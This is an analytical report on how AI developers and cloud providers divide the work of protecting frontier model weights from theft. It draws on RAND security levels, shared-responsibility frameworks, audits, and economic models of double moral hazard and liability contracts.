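# Who protects a frontier AI model in the cloud: the division of security duties between AI developers and their hosts

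## How frontier models come to run on other companies' computers

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Training one and running it for users takes very large numbers of specialized chips. Most companies that develop frontier models rent many of these chips, along with the buildings and power they need, from other companies. The company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, is the developer. The company that owns or operates the computers is the cloud provider, and the largest providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and, by some counts, Oracle) are called hyperscalers. Because the model belongs to the developer but sits on the provider's machines, two companies with separate staffs and budgets share the work of protecting it from theft.

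### Weights and their copies

A trained model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which training software adjusts over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty security and AI experts about the theft of weights. It chose to study weights because they carry the result of everything expensive about a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since exceeded. A thief avoids these costs but still needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, which is the plan by which the numbers fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the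 weights.

During training, a model's weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the training software regularly saves a full copy to disk so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. The finished weights go into storage. To serve users, the developer loads a copy into every group of chips that answers requests, so a popular model exists in many copies. RAND lists five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use by the developer's own staff, public access over the internet, and deployment at a separate organization that runs the model itself. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, a habit she expected developers to curb.

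Encryption protects copies of the model on disk and on the network. But ordinary chips can only calculate with decrypted numbers, so any copy in use is readable in some machine's memory. The public doesn't see most of this use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the total, which was just under $9 billion.

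A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or disable it the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and the thief can easily make more copies. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Thiergart pointed out that whoever has the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. The defender's one physical advantage is the size of the weights. RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to detect or block than the theft of a short document.

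### Who holds the weights and who can log in

In a bare metal arrangement, a developer rents whole physical servers and installs its own operating system and software on them. The developer holds the model's weights, and ordinarily only its own staff can log in to the machines. The provider's technicians still control physical access and the network, replace failed parts, and commonly manage the firmware, the low-level software that starts a server before any operating system loads.

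In a managed model service, by contrast, the cloud provider itself runs the developer's model and sells access to it, using a copy the developer hands over. One example is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models. According to the *Data protection* page of Bedrock's documentation, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes what it calls a deep copy of the developer's inference and training software inside the account and runs the model from there.

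AWS presents this separation as a protection for its customers, whose prompts the developer cannot read. But the developer also cannot read Bedrock's logs, so it cannot check for itself whether someone has copied its weights out of the account and depends on AWS to notice and tell it. The documentation does not mention this effect. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS claims "zero operator access" for the service, subject to terms that vary by model, but that passage is about customers' prompts and the responses they receive, not the weights.

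A developer can also own its data centers, as Google, which trains the Gemini models, does. The developer then controls the weights, the accounts and physical access to the buildings, and has no separate host to share security duties with.

A developer can also have its own data centers without owning every part of them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centers. Under the plan, called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will supply the real estate and power and operate the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which retells the same report. In one such partnership, announced by Macquarie (2026) in August, funds that Macquarie manages and the Singaporean investor GIC would own a platform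 that builds data centers to Anthropic's needs and leases them to the company. Anthropic would gain a say in the design of the buildings but would still not employ everyone who works in them. UA.News gives a commercial motive for the plan, which is that Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it.

### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its cloud arrangements in unusual detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 ahead of a stock market listing. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, an amended version shows that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it does not use the capacity. The Amazon agreement runs until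 April 2036. Amazon and Google are also shareholders in Anthropic.

Anthropic is also turning to cloud companies smaller than the hyperscalers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips at two of them, Nscale and Lambda. In October, Nscale was negotiating to sell Anthropic a second building's worth of capacity in West Virginia for about $45 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026).

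SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, also rents space in its own data centers to Anthropic, a direct rival. In a prospectus passage reproduced by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes renting capacity in Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic under agreements that either side may end on 90 days' notice. By October the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

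Anthropic therefore has six hosts. It describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, though Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic gives no percentages for the split. Anthropic uses its own coordination software to assign jobs across these chips. Outsiders cannot tell which host runs which Claude model, but any host whose chips run a model must have that model's weights on its machines.

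OpenAI's models reach business customers through Microsoft, among others. Microsoft says that it operates the Azure OpenAI Service and built the platform's safety systems. Google is on both sides of the market, since it trains its own models in its own data centers and also rents chips to Anthropic.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a rule they call the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures what they run on it. The rule is older than frontier AI and applies to a shop's website as much as to a language model. To use it, one has to picture a computer service as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below.

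The bottom layer is the building, with its guards, locks and power supply. The next is the hardware, which includes servers, chips, disks and the cables between them. A virtualization layer often sits above the hardware. This software divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps the tenants apart. The operating system runs on top of that, and the application runs on the operating system. For an AI developer, the application is the program that loads the weights and computes answers. The last two layers are identities (the accounts, passwords and keys that control who may do what) and data. The most important data here are the weights.

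Microsoft and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, both publish versions of the shared responsibility model. In Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, a customer that runs its own data center is responsible for the whole stack, and it hands over more of that responsibility as it buys more of a finished service. The customer always remains responsible for its data, endpoints (the devices its staff use), accounts and access management. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* assigns the physical, network, compute and platform layers to CoreWeave, and the data, access, application and customer layers to the client. A client that rents virtual servers is also responsible for the operating system on them and the firewall settings.

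CoreWeave wrote its division of security duties for containers (isolated packages of software) and virtual servers. It also states a general principle that clients are responsible for whatever lies within their "absolute control". This principle makes bare-metal clients responsible for securing the operating system and any virtualization, because they install both. The table applies the two published divisions to AI developers and takes its last column from AWS's account of Bedrock.

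| Layer | Developer's own data center | Rented bare metal | Rented virtual servers | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Developer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hardware | Developer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Virtualization | Developer | Developer, if it uses any | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider |
| Application that runs the model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer writes it, provider runs it |
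| Identities with access to the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider |
| Data (the weights) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider, for its copy |

The last column should be read with caution, because providers write their published divisions of duties for the customer who buys the service, such as a bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model. In its version for AI, Microsoft names three layers (platform, application and usage). It places the protection of weights in the platform layer and says that security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". Under this division, an organization that builds its own model on rented infrastructure is responsible for protecting the weights. If it buys a finished service, the provider is responsible, and Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* accordingly lists "the AI model hosting environment"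 among the things the provider secures. Both versions cover only the provider and the customer. A managed model service also involves the developer, which owns the model but neither operates nor buys the service. The contract between the provider and the developer must therefore set out what the provider owes the developer.

The table assigns duties, but it doesn't show who is able to get in. On rented machines of every kind, each layer depends on the ones beneath it for its security. Software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones can ordinarily read the memory of all of them, however well the customer protects its passwords. On bare metal, someone with access to the hardware or its firmware may be able to do something similar. The developer can therefore carry out its own duties perfectly and still lose the weights through a layer it doesn't control. Likewise, a host can guard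 its building well and still not stop an intruder who logs in with a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers.

### Which attackers, and how much security

How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against each category.

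SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop the standard operations of the leading cyber-capable state institutions, which can carry out more than a hundred a year. SL5 should stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. A developer worried about an intelligence service therefore needs at least SL4, and SL5 if it expects its weights to be among that service's main targets. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

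Anthropic warns in its prospectus that attackers, including nation-states and state-sponsored groups, might break into its systems, and that people might seek jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. There is little evidence on how well developers are prepared. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. This estimate was one informed person's impression, is well over a year old, and did not cover the developers' hosts.

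The security levels are based on expert judgment rather than measurement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The list of attacks behind the levels is less contested, at least for ordinary hacking, and it bears on the division of duties. RAND describes 38 ways to get at weights, most of which attackers have already used in the real world. Eight are likely beyond any attacker below OC4. The list includes unknown software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, tampering with equipment before delivery, eavesdropping on signals that leak from hardware, and physical entry. Strong protection in one place does not make up for weak protection in another, so a developer may guard its main store of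 weights very well and still lose them from another, less protected copy.

RAND addressed its recommendations to AI developers, but a developer that rents its machines cannot carry out all of them. It can cut the number of employees with access to the weights, require two people to approve a sensitive action and keep copies off laptops. It cannot by itself search the data center for hidden devices, screen the provider's technicians or rebuild the facility around special hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which is the kind of change RAND foresees at SL4. Those tasks fall to the provider, or to six providers if the developer uses six hosts. An intelligence service needs only one way in, and it could find one through either the developer or a provider. This leaves open how the two companies should divide the work of defense, since either may leave a gap that the other cannot see.

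## The case that dividing the work makes models safer

Companies that sell computing capacity see the division of security duties as a strength, arguing that a host does some of the work better than its customers could and that a written division gives every task an owner. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), develops the second argument at length. A third argument is that some thefts become harder when the thief has to defeat two organizations.

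### Specialization and scale

A company with its own data center pays for all its guards, security engineers and night shifts, while a cloud provider spreads those costs over its customers. Microsoft argues that organizations with their own data centers probably leave some security tasks undone because they lack the resources, and that moving routine tasks to a provider lets them spend more on the rest.

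Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its own models, describes security measures that its size makes possible. Amazon designs many critical components itself, including chips, and has contract manufacturers build most of its servers. It ships finished racks to central warehouses instead of directly to a cloud region, which makes it harder to tamper with equipment bound for a particular place. Only screened staff with specific approval may enter a data center, and Amazon keeps the entry records for at least ten years. Every AWS machine with AI chips uses Nitro, a set of separate hardware modules that handle networking, storage and the division of the machine into virtual ones. Amazon claims that the design gives people no way to access these modules or the main board.

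The provider also sees attacks on many customers at once. Amazon runs a large network of decoy computers that record what attackers do. Amazon's OECD submission, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, mentions a team that tracks dozens of advanced threat groups. If an intelligence service uses a tool against one customer, the provider may learn to block it for all its customers.

This argument is good when the attack is on buildings and hardware. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes physical entry and tampering with equipment before delivery, and few developers could redesign a server to prevent either. The argument is weaker for tasks a developer could pay for itself. Microsoft is describing an organization with limited resources, which hardly fits a company that has committed $110 billion to Amazon alone. The argument also depends on the size of the host. Anthropic also rents from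 Nscale and Lambda, which have smaller customer bases than Amazon over which to spread the cost of custom hardware.

### Two organizations instead of one

Under an old bookkeeping rule called separation of duties, the clerk who approves a payment should not also send the money, so that a theft takes two dishonest people. Amazon applies the rule within its own workforce, so the teams that build and operate its data centers cannot log in to the software that runs there. When a developer rents computers from a host, the rule can extend across both companies. A technician at the host who steals a disk gets only encrypted data, and needs a key that the developer controls to read it.

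Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an intelligence service has a 10 percent chance of breaking into the developer in a given year and a separate 10 percent chance of breaking into the host. If it needs both, its chance of getting the weights is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If either is enough, its chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 percent, almost twice what it would be with only one company to attack. Dividing the work therefore helps or hurts depending on whether attacks that need both break-ins are more common than attacks that need only one. The 1 percent figure holds only if the two break-ins are independent, and a flaw in software that both companies use would raise it.

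Theft of a stored copy can be an attack of the first kind, provided the developer keeps the encryption key out of the host's reach. Amazon encrypts its own models' checkpoints (the copies saved during training) with keys from an AWS key service. If a developer did the same, Amazon would look after both the disk and the key, and the developer would be relying on Amazon's claim that none of its staff can get into the key service. Theft of a running copy is usually of the second kind, because a stolen login or control of the firmware may be enough by itself.

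In a managed model service, the provider holds the disks, the keys and the running copy of the model. The developer has no access to the account, so the only separation left is between teams at the provider. The argument for dividing the work between two organizations therefore no longer applies to the weights.

### A written line between the parties

In CoSAI's account, when something goes wrong with an AI system, the model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the team that built the application blames the limits of the model, while nobody fixes the fault. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, which announced CoSAI's framework, also argues that delays in establishing who is responsible delay the repair. CoSAI proposes breaking an AI system into components and giving each one exactly one accountable party.

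CoSAI sorts the parties into eight roles, three of which matter most for protecting weights. The *model provider* (the developer, in this report's terms) develops and trains the model, the *AI platform provider* supplies the computers, and *AI model serving* means running the model for users. The other roles are the application developer, the data provider, the supplier of AI agent software, the users, and the people who govern AI within an organization. This improves on the cloud companies' two-party divisions because it includes a role for the developer of a model on Bedrock.

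CoSAI then divides an AI system into five layers and considers four ways of buying it. The table shows the customer's share of the security work for each combination. The two middle columns cover managed platforms, first for models (CoSAI's examples include Bedrock) and then for agents. The last column, infrastructure, covers rented machines.

| Layer | Finished application | Managed AI platform | Managed agent platform | Infrastructure |
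|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

All twenty cells list the provider's share as "provider-managed", which CoSAI defines to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer. It defines "customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. For rented infrastructure, the matrix therefore assigns every layer to both parties, which is the overlap that the one-party rule is meant to prevent. An appendix has a more usable division, in which the customer takes the operating system, the software that serves the model,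 and monitoring, while the provider takes computing hardware, storage and networking.

CoSAI's responsibility tables have no row for weights, so readers have to infer from the roles who protects them. The model provider is responsible for the store of finished models. Whoever serves the model should run it in isolated or confidential environments, and the platform provider should secure the infrastructure against unauthorized access. These tasks are sensible and each has an owner, but the weights pass through all three, and CoSAI does not make any one party responsible for preventing their theft. It does mention model theft in a sample prompt that readers can use to have a chatbot work out who owns that risk.

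Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* names weights and checkpoints among the assets to protect. On rented infrastructure, it makes the cloud provider responsible for securing the usual lower layers. If a third party supplies the model, Oracle tells customers to find out whether that party remains responsible for the model's integrity. According to CoSAI, AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI when the framework came out.

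CoSAI also acknowledges that its framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its task, and it tells organizations to settle those in their contracts.

A written division of duties can also change. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let their data leave AWS's security boundary and be retained for 30 days to use it. InfoQ (2026) attributed the rule to Anthropic, which wanted the data to detect misuse. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* accepted that the setting was the customer's responsibility but criticized AWS for introducing it without warning. The dispute concerned users' data, not model weights, but customers who had relied on the old boundary had to reassess it at short notice.

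### What the hyperscalers promise about weights

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each published a framework for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, and all three cover protecting model weights. Amazon promises security measures against unauthorized access once a model crosses one of its danger thresholds, and says it will not deploy the model if its safeguards fall short. Amazon lists many measures but does not say what class of attacker they should stop.

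Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives models with a high-risk capability protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's SL3 and leaves out state attackers. For models at the critical level, above high, Microsoft promises its strongest safeguards but says security practices need further work and investment before they can be effective.

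Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels directly. For models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google acknowledges that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but judges that stronger security is "likely not warranted" because defenders can automate too and it would hinder innovation. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research. It recommends SL4, the first level meant to stop a leading state's standard operations, only for a model that can fully automate that research, and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

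Google adds that its actual security may often exceed these minimums. It also allows itself to accept a lower level if, for instance, other companies protect similar models no better. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the higher standard for misuse but noted that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment.

These promises cover the hyperscalers' own models. Amazon limits its framework to models "developed by Amazon". Microsoft's framework also covers other companies' models that Microsoft has substantially retrained, but not models it only hosts. A developer that rents machines from these companies therefore cannot rely on the frameworks to protect its own weights. Microsoft says its control of the infrastructure allows an integrated approach to security at every layer, an advantage that a divided arrangement lacks.

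The defenders can fairly reply that an outside developer on AWS gets the same Nitro hardware and guarded buildings as Amazon's own researchers, whatever the framework covers. But the developer doesn't automatically get the way Amazon sets up its researchers' accounts and permissions, and on rented machines that setup is the developer's job. For Bedrock, where Amazon does that job too, AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* claims "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". Its author, AWS's security chief Amy Herzog, does not describe the protection or name an attacker it should withstand.

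### What the auditors check

Customers cannot inspect a hyperscaler's data centers, so they rely on outside auditors. CoSAI includes a SOC 2 report in the minimum evidence a customer should demand from a cloud provider. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, treats SOC 2 or ISO 27001 certification as proof that a provider follows industry standards.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months or a year. To test this, the auditor might pick a sample of employees who left and check whether the company closed their accounts on time.

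ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that the organization has identified its risks, chosen controls, put people in charge of them and reviewed the results. The organization decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and which risks it will accept.

FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services that hold federal agencies' unclassified data. It is more prescriptive and requires a long list of controls, with more for more sensitive data. Its established process includes a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in.

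All three can expose careless mistakes, which help state attackers as much as anyone, but none of them measures whether an intelligence service could get the weights. The penetration test comes closest, but the testers work for a limited time under agreed rules. They do not bribe technicians, intercept shipments of servers or spend years collecting unknown software flaws. The audits also cover only the provider's share of the security duties, so a provider can pass all of them while its customer leaves a password exposed. Microsoft lists SOC 2 and ISO 27001 among its certifications, but for unreleased weights it also uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark.

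Defenders can reply that audits are only the minimum. Amazon cites an outside review of Nitro's design to support its claim that operators cannot get in. Google DeepMind's list of possible measures for Security Level 2+ includes exercises in which its own testers imitate "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, the industry's term for patient, often state-backed attackers. Such exercises are much closer to the right test, but Google doesn't publish their results in the framework, so an outside developer can't tell how the defenses performed.

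### Government clouds

The defenders' best evidence that providers can resist states may be their work for governments. AWS runs GovCloud, isolated regions for US agencies and their contractors. AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats the claim of zero operator access for Bedrock in GovCloud, and the claim again covers prompts and answers. Amazon and Microsoft also operate separate regions for classified work, so agencies that know a good deal about foreign intelligence services evidently trust these companies with secrets.

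That suggests hyperscalers can build stronger protection than they normally sell, but it doesn't show that model weights get it. The models in the GovCloud announcement are open-weight, so anyone may download them and there was nothing to steal. A classified region is secure largely because it is cut off from the public internet, and a developer serving the public cannot cut off every machine. The developer could go further in isolating the machines it uses for training and research, which along with internal use take up most of Anthropic's computing budget. Microsoft expects to need similar protection for its own critical-risk models, including physical limits on the bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world.

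## The case that sharing the duty weakens both parties' effort

The hyperscalers' work for governments suggests that they can protect a model better than they usually do, but economists who study joint work doubt that either the developer or the host has enough reason to improve its protection. Each company pays the full cost of its own precautions, while part of the benefit goes to the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this point to the mistakes of AI agents, arguing that when several parties could each reduce a harm, a rule that spares one of them all of the loss encourages that party to under-invest. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights.

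### Hidden effort on both sides

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost and cannot see how much care one takes. A driver with full theft insurance, for example, may park on a worse street. In double moral hazard, both parties have this tendency. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) studies it in warranties, where the buyer and the seller both affect how well a product performs. The maker of a washing machine decides how well to build it, and the buyer decides how roughly to treat it. A warranty that paid for every breakdown would give the buyer no reason to be careful, while no warranty would give the maker less reason to build well. This helps explain why warranties usually cover only part of the loss.

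A developer and its host are in a similar position. The developer can't easily see how thoroughly the host inspects new servers or how quickly it updates firmware, and the host can't see whether the developer's engineers protect their passwords.

*Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) cites the 2013 theft of more than 100 million customer records from the American retailer Target, which cost the company $148 million. Target's security contractor, FireEye, had apparently detected the attack and warned the company, but its effort was wasted because Target did not act. The case doesn't show whether Target had grown careless because it had hired FireEye, as the theory would predict.

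### One loss cannot fully motivate two companies

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that the theft of a model's weights causes a loss of $10 billion, and count all money in millions of dollars, so that the loss is 10,000. A thief can get in through the developer or through the provider. If the developer spends x a year on security and the provider spends y, the yearly chance of a theft is

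0.04/(1+x) + 0.04/(1+y).

With no spending the chance is 8 percent, and each extra million reduces it by less than the one before. (The formula ignores the small chance that both routes succeed in the same year.)

The efficient choice minimizes the total of both companies' spending and the expected loss. The developer's route contributes 400/(1+x) + x to that total. One more million of spending lowers the first term by about 400/(1+x)², so it pays for itself until that reduction falls to one million, at x = 19. The same calculation gives 19 for the provider. The expected loss is then 40 and the total cost 78.

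Suppose a contract makes the developer bear a share s of any loss, while the provider bears the rest. The developer weighs its spending against its own share of the expected loss, so it stops when (1+x)² = 400s. It will spend 19 only if s is 1, meaning that it bears the whole loss, and the same is true of the provider and its share. Since the two shares add up to 1, no division gives both companies the full incentive.

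| Who bears the loss | Developer spends | Provider spends | Yearly chance of theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient choice, for comparison | 19 | 19 | 0.4% | 78 |
| Each bears half | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0.6% | 83 |
| Provider bears at most 100, developer the rest | 18.9 | 1 | 2.2% | 240 |
| Developer bears everything | 19 | 0 | 4.2% | 439 |
| Each bears the whole loss from its own route | 19 | 19 | 0.4% | 78 |

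An equal division wastes only 5. A cap on the provider's liability, a common contract term, does serious damage. The cap of 100 is 1 percent of the loss, so the provider has so little at stake that its route accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The developer has almost the full incentive to prevent a theft, but its spending protects only its own route.

In the last row, the company that let the thief in pays for the whole loss. Each theft still produces only one loss, but each company now faces the full loss from thefts it could have prevented. This works only if someone can prove which route the thief took, which may be hard when the thief is an intelligence service. If investigators could prove the route for only one in ten of the thefts that came through the provider, and the developer had to bear the loss from the rest, the provider would spend 5.3 and the total cost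 would rise to 108.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) proved a general version of this result for teams whose members divide what they jointly produce and can observe the total but not one another's effort. Border (2004) points out in his lecture notes on the proof, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, that an argument from shares, like the one above, excludes only smooth rules for dividing the output. A team might instead try a rule with a sudden jump, such as a heavy penalty for falling slightly short of a target.

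Border's fuller proof covers these rules too. Suppose output falls a little because one member of a two-person team has slacked. Nobody knows which one, so to deter slacking, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. At the efficient level of effort, that saving is about equal to the missing output. The two cuts together would therefore have to be about twice the missing output, but a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can cut their total pay only by the missing output.

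### Paying someone outside the team

Holmström's solution is to let some of the money leave the team. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. The bonuses are large enough to compensate members for their effort but total less than the team produces. A member who slacks loses the whole bonus, so nobody gains by slacking.

In the example of the stolen weights, the developer would bear its own loss of 10,000 and the provider would pay a fine of 10,000 to a third party, such as a government. Each company would then face the full amount and spend 19. A theft would cost the two companies 20,000 in total, although it destroyed only 10,000 of value. The provider's expected fine would be 40 a year, which it would presumably add to its prices. Hui and colleagues describe a variant called reverse insurance, in which the third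 party pays the client the expected loss in advance, here also 40, and collects from the provider if a breach happens.

With a fine of this size, the two companies could together save 10,000 by hiding the theft from the third party, which would have trouble discovering it. Holmström's result also assumes that the members care only about average gains and losses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the result does not generally hold for members who dislike risk. Amazon might treat a rare fine of $10 billion as a cost of business, but the same fine could ruin a small cloud company, and the threat of a fine it could never pay would add little to its incentive.

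### Contracts that might restore the effort

Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, modeled companies that hire a provider to help protect their systems. They began with the usual contract, in which the provider refunds part of the client's loss after a breach. This contract fails because a larger refund makes the provider more careful and the client less so.

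Lee and colleagues then added a payment to an outsider and found that this fails too. Their result differs from Holmström's because of who writes the contract. In their model, the provider proposes the terms that are best for itself and its clients together. Money paid to an outsider is a loss to that group, so the provider won't offer the terms that are best for everyone. If the money benefits nobody, each breach becomes more costly and the efficient level of effort rises. The provider then makes that effort only if it also refunds its clients in full, in which case the clients stop making an effort. An outside payment may therefore have to be required by law.

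Lee and colleagues propose a contract between the provider and at least two clients. When one client suffers a breach, the provider pays the other clients, and the victim gets no compensation. The victim bears its own loss and the provider has to pay, so both have every reason to be careful. The other clients take the place of Holmström's outsider, and if there are several, they split the payment equally. Lee and colleagues show that this contract restores efficient effort even when one client's security affects another's.

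Such a contract would be awkward for AI developers. If someone stole a client's weights, the cloud provider would have to pay that client's rivals, which would then profit from the theft. Hui and colleagues looked at the standard contracts of eight security providers, including IBM, Verizon and BT, and found that none involved other clients.

They propose two contracts that need only the provider and one client, but both depend on finding out after a breach how careful the client was. In the simpler one, the provider compensates the client in full if the client met an agreed level of effort, and pays nothing otherwise. In the example, that level would be 19. The developer would spend exactly 19 to keep its right to 10,000 in compensation, and the provider would spend 19 because it would bear the loss.

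The other contract reduces the compensation in proportion to the extra risk the client created. If the developer spent 9 instead of 19, the chance of theft would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 percent, and the developer would recover only two-thirds of its loss. Its expected compensation would be 40 either way, so it could not gain by cutting its effort.

A skilled attacker may delete the logs that would have shown the client's effort. Hui and colleagues find that the fixed-level contract still works when the errors are moderate, provided the parties lower the required level to allow for them, but that the proportional contract mostly does not. A liability cap undermines both contracts because they rely on full compensation. With a cap of 100, the provider in the example would again spend only 1, however careful the developer had been. Under such limits, though, these two contracts distort effort less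 than the one that pays other clients.

### How the two companies' efforts combine

So far, each company has protected its own route and neither could do the other's work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to describe three other ways in which efforts can combine. Under *total effort*, the city's safety depends on how much work everyone puts into the wall. Under *weakest link*, it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under *best shot*, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

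These assumptions change the example considerably. The table shows total costs, again in millions of dollars. The yearly chance of theft is 0.08/(1 + x + y) under total effort and 0.08/(1 + min(x, y)) under weakest link. In every column, the chance is 8 percent if nobody spends anything.

| Who bears the loss | Separate routes | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient choice, for comparison | 78 | 56 | 78 |
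| Each bears half | 83 | 59 | 78 |
| Provider bears at most 100, developer the rest | 240 | 56 | 286 |

Under total effort, one company's work can substitute for the other's. Varian shows that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs then does all the work. The cap does no harm here, because the developer spends 27.1 and makes up for the provider's lack of effort. Dividing the loss equally is slightly worse, because neither company has the full incentive and they spend only 19 between them.

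Best shot gives the same totals. A stolen disk comes close to this case if only the developer holds the encryption key.

The weakest-link results are almost the opposite. Neither company gains by doing more than the other, so each matches the other until further effort is no longer worthwhile for itself. An equal division produces the efficient level of 19 each. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that extra effort by one member always helps. But under the cap, the provider stops at 1.8, and the developer stops there too because anything more would be wasted. Even with an equal division, both companies could do little if each expected little of the other.

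Varian's remedy is a negligence rule, under which a company pays for the other's loss only if it failed to meet a required standard of care. The standard also gives both companies a common target. Existing audits such as SOC 2 are a poor basis for that standard when the attacker is an intelligence service.

Equal division works well only in this extreme case. Hui and colleagues also modeled efforts that reinforce each other more gradually. They found that under the best simple refund, each party makes half the efficient effort.

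One break-in may be enough to steal a running copy of a model, so this kind of theft is closer to the separate-routes or weakest-link case than to the total-effort case. It is closer still to weakest link if an intelligence service studies both companies and picks the easier target. A cap does the most damage in the separate-routes and weakest-link cases.

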